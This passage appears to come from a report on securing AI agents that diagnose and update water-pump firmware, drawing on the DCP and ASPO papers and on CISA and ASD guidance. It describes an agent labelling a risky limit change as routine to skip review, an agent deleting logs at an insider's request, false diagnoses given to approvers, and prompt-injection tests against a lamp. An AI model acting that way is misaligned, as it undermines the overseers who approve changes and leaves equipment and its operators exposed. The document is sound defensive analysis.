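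A trial will miss any fault that takes longer than the observation period to appear, however many pumps the maker watches. Some firmware counts the milliseconds since its last restart in a 32-bit number, which overflows after 2^32 milliseconds, or 49.7 days. If the new version crashes at that point, all 200 pumps pass a one-week trial, and the maker updates the others. The first 200 then fail about a week before the rest, which gives the maker time to send a correction or restart the other pumps in turn to reset their counters.

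The low-pressure fault depends on a condition rather than on time, so it may give no such warning. If 2 per cent of sites run dry once a year, at random times, the chance that any of the 200 runs dry in a given week is about 7 per cent, even though the whole fleet would have about 400 dry wells a year. A trial in a wet month would be even less likely to include one, and a security fix can't wait for summer. The bench test is a much better way to find this fault, but the rollout is still useful for finding faults that nobody thought to test for.

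The first pumps to receive new firmware should include some of each kind, with staff nearby at the riskier sites. If the maker chooses only sites where a failure would do little damage, and those all draw water from a town supply, the pumps may never run dry, and the trial won't show how the firmware handles that. The maker also needs some evidence that doesn't come from the new firmware, such as a technician's measurements, because malicious firmware could falsely report that the motor is healthy. Someone who can imitate pumps could also report false failures to delay a security fix.

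A device that keeps a backup copy of its firmware can also restore that copy automatically if the new version doesn't confirm within a few minutes that it is working. This recovers a pump that crashes or can't reach the server after an update. But the bad update starts normally and connects to the server, so the pump keeps it.

### Permitted commands and value ranges

Some repairs don't require new firmware. If the low-pressure delay were a setting with a permitted range of 1 to 5 seconds, the agent could adjust it but could not set it to 60 seconds. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) describes a system (DCP) that applies such limits to a language model's commands.

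Each device has a file that lists its permitted actions, the permission each action requires, and the type, unit and range of each value. A program called the Bridge runs on a host computer between the model and the device. It rejects unknown actions, out-of-range values, and actions the model's session doesn't have permission for. Permissions are signed and expire after a set time.

The Bridge runs these checks, and the device treats every message as having already passed them. The device can check a signature on each message, but this is optional. Without signatures, an attacker who reached the device by another route, as in the home network that accepted forged commands, would bypass all of the Bridge's limits. The pump maker should repeat the most important range checks in the controller.

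DCP also has no step in which a person confirms an action. Instead, it offers a dry run, in which the device predicts the result of a command without executing it. Yang recommends a dry run before irreversible actions such as unlocking a door. But the device returns the prediction to the caller, and a model working from a false diagnosis may not detect a problem with it. The pump maker would have to show the prediction to a person and wait for an answer.

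Yang tested the checks on a smart lamp with three tools, for setting the brightness, changing a text label and restarting. Five models received 60 adversarial prompts, three times each, and produced 675 tool calls. Yang ran these calls through DCP's checks and those of the plain Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

DCP rejected all 138 attempts to use the restart command without permission, while plain MCP rejected none. Any working permission check should achieve this, and the MCP version in the comparison had none. In the out-of-range tests, when a prompt asked for a brightness of 200, the models usually sent 100, which is valid. DCP's rejection rate of only 11 per cent in those tests is therefore less worrying than it looks.

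The injection tests produced 160 calls. In 153 of them, the model copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label, and in the other seven it tried to restart the lamp. DCP blocked all seven restarts and 118 of the labels, for a rejection rate of 78 per cent. The other 35 labels would have reached the lamp. In an earlier run, DCP had no limits on the length or pattern of text, so it let every label through. Yang then added those limits, so the 78 per cent comes from a design already corrected for this kind of attack, and attacks worded differently might get through more often.

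A pump's site name is the equivalent of the label. If an attacker's text got into the site name, the pump would send that text back in its next log record, where the diagnosing model would read it.

DCP needs little enough storage and memory to run on simple controllers. It used 27.6 kilobytes of storage and 0.6 kilobytes of working memory on a test device, with no measurable delay compared with a format that had no such checks. But it checks each command separately, so a model permitted to start and stop a motor could overheat it by doing so every few seconds. Yang acknowledges that the permissions don't limit how often a model uses them. DCP also doesn't inspect firmware, and a new firmware version can change what a permitted command does.

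### A choice among ten security measures

*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes ASPO, a system that gives the models less freedom. ASPO protects gateways, the small computers that connect devices to a wider network. It has ten security measures, such as blacklisting and dividing the network into segments.

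1. Several models read a structured summary of an attack and propose measures from the list.
2. Ordinary code selects the best-scoring set that has no internal conflicts and fits the gateway's limits on processing, memory, delay and energy. It also sets the order.
3. Another model turns the selection into a plan, which a gate in ordinary code checks and a final model audits.
4. If the plan fails, the gateway uses a simple default, such as limiting the rate of traffic.

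Because code sets the order, the selection can carry at most 10 bits, one for each measure. A DCP label can carry more because it can hold a sentence. The drawback is that ASPO can't respond to an attack that none of its ten measures fits.

The evaluation provides little evidence that the selection is useful. The gate rejected 496 of 500 plans in one run and 995 of 1,000 in another, so the gateways almost always used the default. Jamshidi and colleagues interpret this as strict enforcement of the safety rules. But the logged reasons cover only 22 rejections in the first run and 40 in the second, and a simple formatting error in most plans could have produced the same totals. The paper also reports that 30 per cent of plans with two measures were approved in the first run. The confidence interval for that rate implies dozens of approvals, but only four plans passed in that run.

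The team argued that the design resists prompt injection but didn't test this. It replayed recorded attack traffic and took the attack type from the dataset's correct labels. The fixed list of actions prevents a model from inventing one, but an attacker might still get it to choose a harmful action, such as blacklisting a waterworks' own server. The code selects only from the models' proposals, so an attacker could also block the right measure by getting the models to leave it out. A typical decision took about 22 seconds, far too long to protect a motor that has run dry.

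The pump maker could use the fixed list without the rest of the system. For example, engineers could test low-pressure delays of 2, 3 and 5 seconds on a real pump, then let the agent choose among them. The agent would have to ask an engineer for any other delay.

### What official guidance asks for

CISA and ASD's ACSC published voluntary principles for AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025, with other US agencies and partners from five more countries. Official websites still carried the first version in mid-2026, and it seems to be the latest.

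They describe language models as typically running on business networks, using data exported from the equipment. They prefer that the control network send data out without giving the AI system permanent access. Where AI does influence control, operators should limit what it can do without a person involved and be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They should also keep a known good state to restore, and log the AI's decisions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary programs.

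Operators should ask suppliers how they have built AI into their products, and make sure that AI features can be switched off. They should also ask how suppliers develop their software, because a waterworks whose pumps contain no AI could still receive firmware that a model wrote after reading another customer's logs.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, gives newer guidance on agents. It covers ordinary IT systems, so it applies directly to the pump maker's build pipeline. For governing AI in operational technology, it refers readers to the December principles. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, giving them more freedom in stages, and keeping a way to return to an earlier version. Taken literally, the guidance rules out using an agent to change motor protection, even with a careful reviewer.

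In one scenario from guidance by ASD's ACSC and its partners, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs updates to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that any request to delete them wait for a person's approval. At the pump maker, such a deletion could remove the username that started the incident. A separate notice from ASD's ACSC, *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, announces advice on how the harness affects security and operational risk.

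### Approval based on the model's account

The May guidance calls for human approval of actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and for designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise the agent could classify its change to the low-pressure limit as routine maintenance and avoid review. The pump maker can require an engineer to approve any change to the files that set the motor limits, however the agent classifies it.

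The engineer may then receive a message that some pumps restart because of brief false readings, that the agent has extended a delay, and that all tests pass. Agents can make a false diagnosis more credible by adding true details, as they did in the AIOpsDoom trials. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposals are bad, and that honest and manipulated accounts look equally convincing. An engineer who rejects 20 per cent of the proposals based on these accounts will, on average, reject two bad ones and 198 good ones, so 1 per cent of the approved proposals will still be bad.

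Approval can still stop a release that nobody ordered, as long as the approver's credential is separate from the pipeline's. The engineer may also have relevant knowledge that the model lacks. For example, an engineer who has seen these seals fail after ten seconds without water would object to a limit of 60 seconds, but only if the message includes that number.

Giving the engineer better evidence helps more than making the engineer stricter. Ordinary code could show the engineer the changed line, the original log records and the result of the dry-well test. If the engineer then caught eight of the ten bad proposals and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the good ones, the engineer would approve about 940 proposals, of which two, or 0.2 per cent, would be bad. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for firmware.

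CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that operators also ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reached its decision. This could expose an ordinary mistake, but a misled model may just repeat the attacker's explanation in more detail. The agencies consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology. For the bad update, the engineer could instead ask a technician at one of the affected sites to test the supposedly faulty sensor.
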